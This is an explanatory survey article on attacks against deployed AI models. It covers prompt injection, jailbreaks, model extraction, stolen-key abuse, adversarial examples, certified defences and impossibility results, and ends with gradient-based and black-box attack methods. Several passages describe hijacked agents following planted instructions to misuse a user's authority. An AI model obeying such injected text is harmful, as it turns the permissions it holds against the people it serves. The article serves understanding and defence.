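# Adversarial inputs and the abuse of APIs and access rights in attacks on deployed AI models

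## How deployed AI models are reached and what an attacker can control

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or programs are using. Attackers attack these models in two ways. They can send an adversarial input, which is any input crafted to make a model behave as the attacker wants or to degrade its service. They can also abuse the addresses that accept requests to the model, the keys that grant access to those addresses, and permissions broader than anyone's job requires.

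Researchers studied crafted inputs before chatbots existed, and much of that work concerned the adversarial example, an ordinary input, typically an image, altered slightly so that a model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites well-known cases, including stop signs that a vision system took for speed limit signs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025 to give the field a common vocabulary. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Large language models (LLMs) are generative. They accept free text from nearly anyone, and companies have connected them to mailboxes, databases and code, so a crafted sentence can now lead to the misuse of access rights.

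### One request, from login to reply

Suppose a shopper asks an online shop's assistant why a refund is late. The shop rents its model from a provider. The shopper logs in, and the shop's server sends the question to the provider along with the shop's own key. The shopper's login and the shop's key are both credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that prove to a service who is calling. Each credential calls for two checks. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorisation establishes what that caller may do. Even if the shop authenticates every customer correctly, a customer can still open someone else's order if the authorisation check is missing or faulty. The shopper controls only the message, but a thief with the shop's key can write everything the shop's server could, because the provider can't tell the two apart.

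Programs send requests to a deployed model or service through an API (application programming interface). Each endpoint is an address in the API that accepts one kind of request, such as "answer this prompt" or "delete this model". Anyone who passes an endpoint's checks can send it requests, and if it has no checks, anyone who finds it can do so. Callers often control more than the text. Some services let them set the temperature, which governs how random the choice of each word is. Some also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or fragments of words), with a usual maximum of 20 tokens according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

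The server places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the shopper's message. Normally only the shop's developers write this prompt, but it is stored in a file or database, and anyone who can edit it there can change the assistant for every shopper. The reported break-in at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, illustrates this danger.

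Providers try to separate text from different authors by labelling it. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), its published rules for how its models should behave, used "platform" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for those of the application's builder, and "user" for end users and for data in general. The application sets these labels, not the model. An end user therefore cannot give a message developer rank by asking, though someone who steals the application's API key presumably can. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the later order of authority as platform, developer, user, then guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this order the Chain of Command. It describes how the model should weigh its instructions but does not guarantee that the model will do so.

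To answer the question, the assistant also fetches documents, such as the refund policy, the order record and perhaps an email from the courier. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It creates a security risk because people who never talk to the assistant can get text into its input. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the hiring system to approve the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content, such as a web page or email, that a model reads on someone else's behalf.

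The model receives all of this text together. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but current defences against prompt injection try to overlay that distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. This view seems more useful because it shifts attention from filtering the text to limiting the model's authority.

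The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are harder to reach because the developer sets them. Some providers let customers fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a developer publishes the parameters, every user can do the same with their own copy.

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by issuing refunds, sending email or running code. Each tool's result goes back into the prompt, so whoever wrote the content a tool fetched gets another chance to steer the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in such systems. In this pattern, an agent acting with the user's authority reads hostile content that causes it to use that authority for the attacker's purpose.

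Finally, the reply may go to other programs as well as the shopper's screen. If a program inserts it into a web page or runs it as a command, an attacker who shapes the reply can reach that program too. The person who asked also learns something about the model from every reply.

### What attackers want, and what they know

NIST classifies attacks by the system property the attacker wants to violate. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the service promptly and reliably. One type, the energy-latency attack, uses an input that makes a model take far more computation or time than usual, and it requires only the ability to send queries. An attack on integrity makes the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one. Examples are the misread stop sign and a summary of a web page that contains what the page's author wanted it to contain.

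Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" to cover leaks of any restricted information, including details of the model itself as well as personal data. The term therefore covers model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's replies to copy its behaviour or recover some of its parameters. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes the usual method. The attacker sends many queries, collects the answers, and trains a separate model on them, treating them as the correct outputs. One motive is to avoid paying for each query to the original model.

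For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has restricted. The attacker is typically a user who jailbreaks the model, using their own input to get it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The victim may never have used the system. The same technique can serve different goals, and NIST lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

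Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see replies. Grey-box covers the range between, and papers define it differently. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), for example, assumes a grey-box attacker who knows the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the training set, and holds a sample of similar data. White-box tests deliberately assume an unusually well-informed attacker to show how a defence holds up in the worst case. For the same reason, researchers value adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat and so test it harder than attacks designed before it existed.

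An attacker can move between these categories over time. Successful model extraction brings a black-box attacker closer to white-box knowledge. Practicing on a published model does too, because some inputs that work on it also work on closed models. With what MITRE calls *Full AI Model Access*, the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can craft and test inputs offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice.

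### Positions of access

In practice, an attacker's access usually matters more than their knowledge of the model. NIST's scheme for generative AI distinguishes four capabilities: sending queries, controlling resources that the model will read, controlling training data, and controlling the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe attackers by their position, from the prompt user to the insider. The table combines the two approaches and adds the stolen key, which allows LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials or open endpoints to run language models at the owner's expense.

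| Position | What the attacker can write or set | Main attack families | Typical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Messages to a public chat page or an endpoint without checks | Jailbreaks, extraction of the system prompt, adversarial examples, energy-latency attacks; LLMjacking where an endpoint is open | Misuse, wrong classifications, exposed instructions, slow service, higher bills |
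| Ordinary customer | Many queries, often with sampling settings | The same, refined over many replies; model extraction by imitation; probing for training data | A copied model, leaked data |
| Customer with fine-tuning or probability outputs | Training examples for a private copy; requests for token probabilities | Recovery of parameters, removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Loss of trade secrets, a copy that no longer refuses |
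| Author of content the model will read | Web pages, emails, CVs, code, tool results | Indirect prompt injection, poisoning of retrieved documents | False answers, leaks of the reader's data, actions with the reader's rights |
| Holder of a stolen key | Whatever the key's owner could send or change | LLMjacking, theft of stored data, any customer's attack under another name | Large bills, exposed data, blame for the victim |
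| Insider with write access | System prompts, documents, permissions, logs, model versions | Direct alteration or deletion, theft of data or weights | Changed behaviour for every user, loss of service |

These attackers are listed roughly in order of increasing power. Someone who plants text in a web page ranks above a paying customer because an assistant that follows the text acts with somebody else's permissions. That advantage mostly disappears if the assistant has no tools and no private data. The web page's author is weaker than the customer in one respect, which is that they may never see a reply, and this makes attempts hard to improve. "Insider" means anyone with an insider's rights, including an outsider who has stolen them.

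An attacker can also study a model through an ordinary, legitimate subscription and then attack applications built with it. Many products rent the same few models, as MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes, so they share weaknesses. Attackers can also combine different kinds of access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for the assistant to retrieve it, and uses the assistant's resulting behaviour to gain further access.

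### Why ordinary break-ins belong in the same account

Much of the lower half of the table has little to do with machine learning. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of these systems and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That scope is sensible for a taxonomy of machine learning, but someone who runs an assistant faces both kinds of attack. An attacker with a stolen key can get in without a clever prompt, and one who can edit the system prompt has no reason to use prompt injection.

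The effect of an injected instruction also depends on the permissions the operator gave the agent, which is a question of authorisation. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of hostile techniques against AI systems, puts access to models, credential theft and privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions than one started with) in a single matrix, and notes that agents commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts. NIST's taxonomy, in its discussion of supply chains, also cites studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that security should consider the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage. An analysis of these attacks should therefore cover crafted inputs and abused access together, and carefully identify which of them did the damage in a given case.

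### What a success rate means

Most experiments on crafted inputs report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The number is nearly useless without the count of attempts behind it. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. It fails with probability 0.99, fails twice running with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and fails 100 times running with probability 0.99^100, about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. For a success probability p and K attempts, the formula is

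1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 299. A program can make 299 attempts in under an hour.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the next, and that p stays fixed. When these assumptions fail, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. It overestimates the chance if the model has all randomness switched off, because repeating an input returns the same reply, or if the service blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, because the series ends early. It may underestimate the chance if the attacker learns from each refusal and adapts.

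A subtler error arises when goals differ in difficulty. If an attacker has 100 goals and each has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 63 will have been reached after 100 attempts each. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the total stays at one. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this problem in experiments on Llama 2, an older open model. Across most sampling settings, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20%, but the share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because more goals had moved from practically no chance to a small one.

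Published success rates often give the share of goals reached at least once, and papers do not always state how many attempts each goal received. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that credited one method with 89% after 392 attempts per goal and a rival with 31% after one attempt per goal. With 392 attempts, a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed the effect directly in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. When they sampled one reply from Llama 2 to each of 50 forbidden requests, none of the requests succeeded. When they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, their stricter judge counted a success on half of them.

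That judge is usually another program, and it makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because its mistakes lean in different directions, the systems appear to score 60% and 46%. Judges can disagree far more than that. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks scored 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% when a language model graded the content.

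### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show that a weakness must exist under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular product meets them. Laboratory experiments allow controlled comparisons on known models, though the results date quickly as developers replace those models. Tests of agents are closer to real use because the agents have tools and encounter hostile documents in a simulated office, but researchers still choose the tasks and the attacks. Studying how real attackers behave requires field measurement, for instance with a honeypot, a decoy service that records what attackers do to it. A honeypot provides data only on the attackers who interact with it. Surveys cover more organisations, but they depend on what respondents noticed and chose to admit. Case reports establish that something happened at least once but rarely how often, and many come from companies that sell protection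 against attacks.

Research effort is also uneven. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 2,521 distinct groups. In their taxonomy, 377 of 507 entries, about 74%, concern getting past safety training. The three main benchmarks they audited cover at most 6 of the 24 combinations of target and technique, and none of the six benchmarks they examined tests disruption of service. These proportions reflect what researchers write about, and attackers may well have other priorities. The count also excludes the use of stolen keys, because the audit covers only attacks that arrive through the model's input.

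## What theory says about why crafted inputs work

Theorists first studied crafted inputs on image classifiers, where the input is a list of numbers and the size of a change can be measured exactly. They wanted to know why a change too faint to see can alter a model's answer, and whether a defence could be proven to prevent this. Language models raise the same questions, but text has no obvious equivalent of a faint change. Much of the theory about language models consists of proofs that some kind of perfect defence is impossible.

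### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A simple linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results, written w·x. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so x is a list of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. In this example, each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, about 0.03, which people hardly notice.

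An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 4.8 could cut the probability of one answer from 92% to 8%.

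For an input with n values, weights of average size m and a maximum change of ε per value, changes aligned with the weights can shift the weighted sum by εmn, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with √n. This is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise but fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for crafted inputs to fool them, because engineers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. They treated each network as linear around a given image, which let them quickly compute changes that fooled several kinds of network. On this account, an input crafted on one model often works on another because the effect depends on the direction of the change, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear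 classifier both misread an altered digit, they picked the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

The strict version of the linearity account is false. Many modern networks consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, and if linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its altered copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that a network is more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Small changes to an input can probably still add up to a large change in the score, since a score can climb steadily across many pieces. But this doesn't explain why networks learn weights that make them so vulnerable.

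### Fragile clues in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for an explanation in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Some features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using them, because it rewards the use of anything that predicts the label.

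In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and most of the collection looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all the images of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible shapes consistently matched the wrong label, and the network still scored 43.7%. The imperceptible alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

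The finding has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the result to medical images, where the labels would all look wrong to specialists.

Fragile features are not a complete explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed in a footnote that adversarial examples could have other causes. Crawford and colleagues measured how much those causes matter. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starts and checked whether each successful alteration also affected the copies. They took an alteration that did to be exploiting something in the data, and one that didn't to be exploiting a quirk of the original network. When the attacker could change each value by only 1/255,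 64.3% of successful alterations barely affected the copies. At 8/255, the usual attack size, the figure was 0.2%. Fragile features therefore account for nearly all successful alterations at that size, at least for this network and this kind of attack. The quirks should also matter less to a black-box attacker who practises on a different model, since they don't carry over.

Researchers still disagree about the reverse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, that network got 42.2% right under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, whereas a network trained directly on attacks got 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are truly useful and, by Crawford and colleagues' account, treats such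 a gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead found that the new network had gone back to using fragile features, which the "robust" images still contained.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates its neighbours. This normally does little harm, but an attacker can slightly change many neighbours at once until their combined effect overwhelms the target feature. As in the linear account, small changes add up, but here they do so inside the network. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training on attacks reduced the overlap.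 In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training on attacks reduced overlap, which they measured indirectly.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to Ilyas and colleagues' account. Training on attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and can store them with less overlap. In a synthetic dataset with known fragile features, the network dropped exactly those.

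In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain adversarial examples by the shape of the regions that networks assign to each class. They collected images that a network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions those images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the same measure gave about 10 for natural photographs of one class. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is only a small change away from it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, but even the best had about 250 dimensions. The search for high-confidence images began from random noise and stopped once the network was confident, which probably inflates the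 count. The comparison across networks is a correlation, so it can't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. One explains how small changes accumulate, another covers which directions carry information, and the rest deal with how networks store that information and what shape their classes take. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. For language models, Salvatore and colleagues only conjecture that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish inputs lead a model to predict it confidently.

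### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular input, however much the attacker knows.

The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved an exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the winning class has probability at least p, with p above one half. Then no change shorter than

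R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R about 0.64.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers that give the winning class probability p around the original image, a given change lowers that probability most for a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. Moving the image by a distance d lowers this classifier's winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about how the network works. It is also the best possible, because for any longer change some classifier with the same p would fail.

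A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the attack in the linear example, which changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. The length of that change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, while a radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of only about 3/255. To reach 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to get roughly 99.97% of noisy copies right. Adding more noise extends the radius but obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct at radius 0.5, using a model that was right 67% of the time without an attack. At radius 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. The defender also has to estimate p by sampling, so each certificate takes many runs of the model and holds with high confidence, not certainty.

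### Why certificates transfer badly to text

Researchers can't add Gaussian noise to words, so they delete pieces of the input at random and measure an attack by its number of edits. Huang, Marchant, Lucas and colleagues (2023) showed in *RS-Del* that random deletion alone protects against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. On a malware detector, they certified 91% accuracy against any 128 single-byte edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the same mechanism to text classification by deleting each token with a fixed probability.

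The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse an instruction with one edit, and a faithful paraphrase may change every word. *CluCERT* (2025) makes the related criticism that masking words at random damages grammar and sense, and that the resulting certificates are ineffective against changes that preserve the meaning. An attacker who plants a paragraph in a web page also makes far more edits than a certificate with a small radius covers. Image certificates can carry over to models that take both pictures and text, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers only the picture, so the prompt stays unprotected.

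A different approach checks shortened versions of the prompt. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), a procedure called erase-and-check removes tokens and runs a safety filter on what remains. If an attacker has added a few tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, and the filter only needs to recognise that one. The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter is on plain requests. But the number of versions grows quickly, reaching 166,750 for a 100-token prompt in which up to three added tokens could sit anywhere. False alarms also accumulate. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, 20 checks would flag 18% of harmless prompts. Real mistakes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the procedure erases more tokens.

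Smoothing is also harder to apply to free-text answers, because it takes a vote among fixed classes, and two different replies to the same question may both be fine. Certifying a chatbot's reply first requires a judge to decide which replies count as the same, and that judge can also make mistakes.

### One stream for instructions and data

Many attacks on language models exploit the fact that instructions and data arrive in a single stream of tokens, rather than depending on tiny changes to the input. The labels that mark who wrote what are also tokens or learned signals in that stream, so they influence the model's behavior but don't determine it.

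Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) turn this into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model converts each token into a list of numbers using the same table whoever wrote it, so "send" in the system prompt and "send" in an email start out identical. Later layers add context, from which the model can guess the source. Let TV be the total variation distance between its internal representations of trusted and untrusted text, which is 0 if they match perfectly and 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

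½(1 − TV).

At a distance of 0.98, for example, it misjudges 1% of cases. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside this shared pipeline can guarantee perfect control. They assume that trusted and untrusted text go through the same computation, that text carries no unforgeable mark of its source, and that decisions such as whether to call a tool come from that computation. The theorem doesn't cover models that process the two kinds of text separately, or systems where a separate program authorises tool calls.

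The result is weaker than its headline claim in two ways. For the deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that the representations overlap but don't estimate by how much, so the error could be tiny. They also define perfect control as making the same decision for every encoding of the same content. They read "same content" so narrowly that a system could pass this test and still follow a plainly worded command in an email every time. The theorem formalises a real weakness, but it doesn't cover everything people call prompt injection.

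### What the impossibility proofs assume

Many products place a wrapper in front of the model to filter or rewrite prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no such wrapper can be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. In a simplified example, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If it is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not safe. If danger also rises steeply enough compared with what the wrapper can correct, a whole region beyond the threshold remains unsafe.

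The proof is computer-checked, so any doubt is about whether its assumptions fit real filters. The theorem assumes continuity, and a filter that blocks a prompt outright makes the kind of jump that this assumption excludes. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and say the theorem also does not cover safety training, output filters, human review or changes to the model itself. Their version for finite sets of prompts does not need continuity. In that version, a complete defence must send different prompts to the same result, which is hardly a defect, because a filter is meant to send many dangerous prompts to one refusal.

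In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography instead of geometry to prove that some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. It is realistic to assume that filters are weaker than models, because a filter as capable as the model would be expensive and would need safeguards of its own. They also prove an impossibility result for output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model, under a specially constructed standard of harm.

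But the theorem shows only that at least one model defeats all fast filters, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use.

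A third group of results comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend, and assumes the system can run any computation and faces an unlimited range of inputs. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues similarly that filtering a model's output by meaning can be undecidable. It also raises a more practical problem, which is that someone can assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces.

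*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) acknowledges that a deployed model with a fixed input limit can be evaluated exactly, since it is a finite object and every prompt could in principle be tested. In practice there are too many prompts to test, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The undecidability results apply more directly to agents that write and run programs. Even for these agents, a gatekeeper can restrict approval to programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones.

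### From "no perfect filter" to "defence is futile"

Rao and Choudhury (2024) argue in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they mark as work in progress, that no perfect jailbreak classifier can exist. They call testing powerful models on a fixed dataset "a futile exercise", but they also write that prevention "is not difficult" once people know the attack strategies.

The theorems establish that every defence of a certain kind lets some harmful input through, but defence is futile only if attackers can also find such inputs easily and gain from using them. Ball and colleagues show that attacks are easy, but on a model built for the proof. Bhatt and colleagues compute a minimum volume for the band of prompts just under the danger threshold, which still count as safe. With ten dimensions, a band 0.1 wide and a smoothness constant of 1, the minimum is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Pant and colleagues compare prompt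 injection to the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker's data run as code. No single fix ended buffer overflows, but about three decades of layered defences largely contained them.

Attackers search for inputs that work, so the rarity of such inputs is not enough to protect a model. A defence has to make them hard to find even by deliberate search. In the linear example, random changes would practically never move the score by 4.8, which is 55 standard deviations, but an attacker who knows the weights can do it in one step.

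*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable if the model's possible answers are not concentrated in an extremely safe region and the attacker can shift their probabilities by a bounded amount. It also notes that an attacker needs 1/p calls on average to get a harmful answer that has probability p. A defence that cuts p from 1% to 0.01% therefore raises the average from 100 calls to 10,000. At one cent per call, the attacker pays $100 instead of $1, which would deter few people. But if the service also closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts instead of about ten.

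Defenders can make attacks rare or difficult without making them impossible. This helps less when many people can reuse one attack, because only the first has to find it. It also helps less when one attacker has many targets. An email that hijacks an assistant 0.01% of the time still succeeds about 100 times if a million assistants read it.

Where even one successful attack is unacceptable, a stronger guarantee has to come from outside the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its source. A computer-checked theorem limits how untrusted data can influence trusted results, and one version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an agent can meet the paper's definition of security if, as soon as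 it reads untrusted text, it permanently gives up the tools an attacker could exploit. The proof covers injections whose timing is fixed in advance, but not a model that inspects a secret before deciding whether to obey. It also assumes that the component that plans the agent's steps is trustworthy.

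## Laboratory tests of inputs that change a model's answer

Spammers were rewording messages to fool learned filters years before deep networks could recognise photographs. A typical filter learned how strongly each word suggested spam and added up the evidence, so a spammer could append innocent words until the total fell below the threshold. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed this contest as a game. They calculated the changes that would get a message past a given filter with the least effort, and then how a filter that expected those changes should score messages.

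Deep image networks have a similar weakness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give a wrong answer they had chosen. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network classified a school bus as an ostrich. Many of them were also misclassified by other networks, including some with a different design or different training images. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed the weakness to the networks' linear behaviour, published the field's best-known example. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

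### How an attacker uses the gradient

Engineers train a network with the help of a number called the loss, which is high when the answer is wrong. Software calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights to lower it. An attacker with a copy of the network can run almost the same calculation with the weights fixed and the picture free to move. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. It has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss:

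x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where ε is the largest change the attacker allows for any value.

The gradient serves the same purpose as the weights in the linear classifier, so the attacker raises each input value whose gradient is positive and lowers each one whose gradient is negative. Only the sign matters, because each value has its own limit and the attacker can change every value by the full amount allowed.

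A single step is reliable only close to the original picture, because the gradient changes as the picture does. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every value within ε of its original. Researchers call this projected gradient descent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

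### Attacks with less access

Owners rarely publish the parameters of a commercial model, so an outside attacker usually cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can instead build a substitute by model extraction. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first released in 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues tested services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained and hosted classifiers for customers. They had each service train a model to recognize handwritten digits, then attacked that model using only the labels it returned.

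Papernot and colleagues began with a small set of digits and asked a hosted model to label them. They trained a substitute model on those labels, used its gradients to alter the digits in the directions that changed its answers most, and asked for labels on the new images. After a few rounds, the substitute placed its boundaries between digits roughly where the hidden model did. They then made adversarial examples against the substitute and submitted them to the service. MetaMind's model misread 84.24% of them after 6,400 labelling queries. Amazon's misread 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, after 800 queries each. Digits are an easy target, and the changes were large enough to see, though a person could still read the digits. The experiment nevertheless showed that hiding a model's parameters doesn't prevent the attack.

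An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the service's replies, without a substitute model. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it, and compare the two answers. Doing this for every value in a 32 × 32 colour picture would take 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries for a single gradient. Practical methods use fewer queries by shifting all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results.

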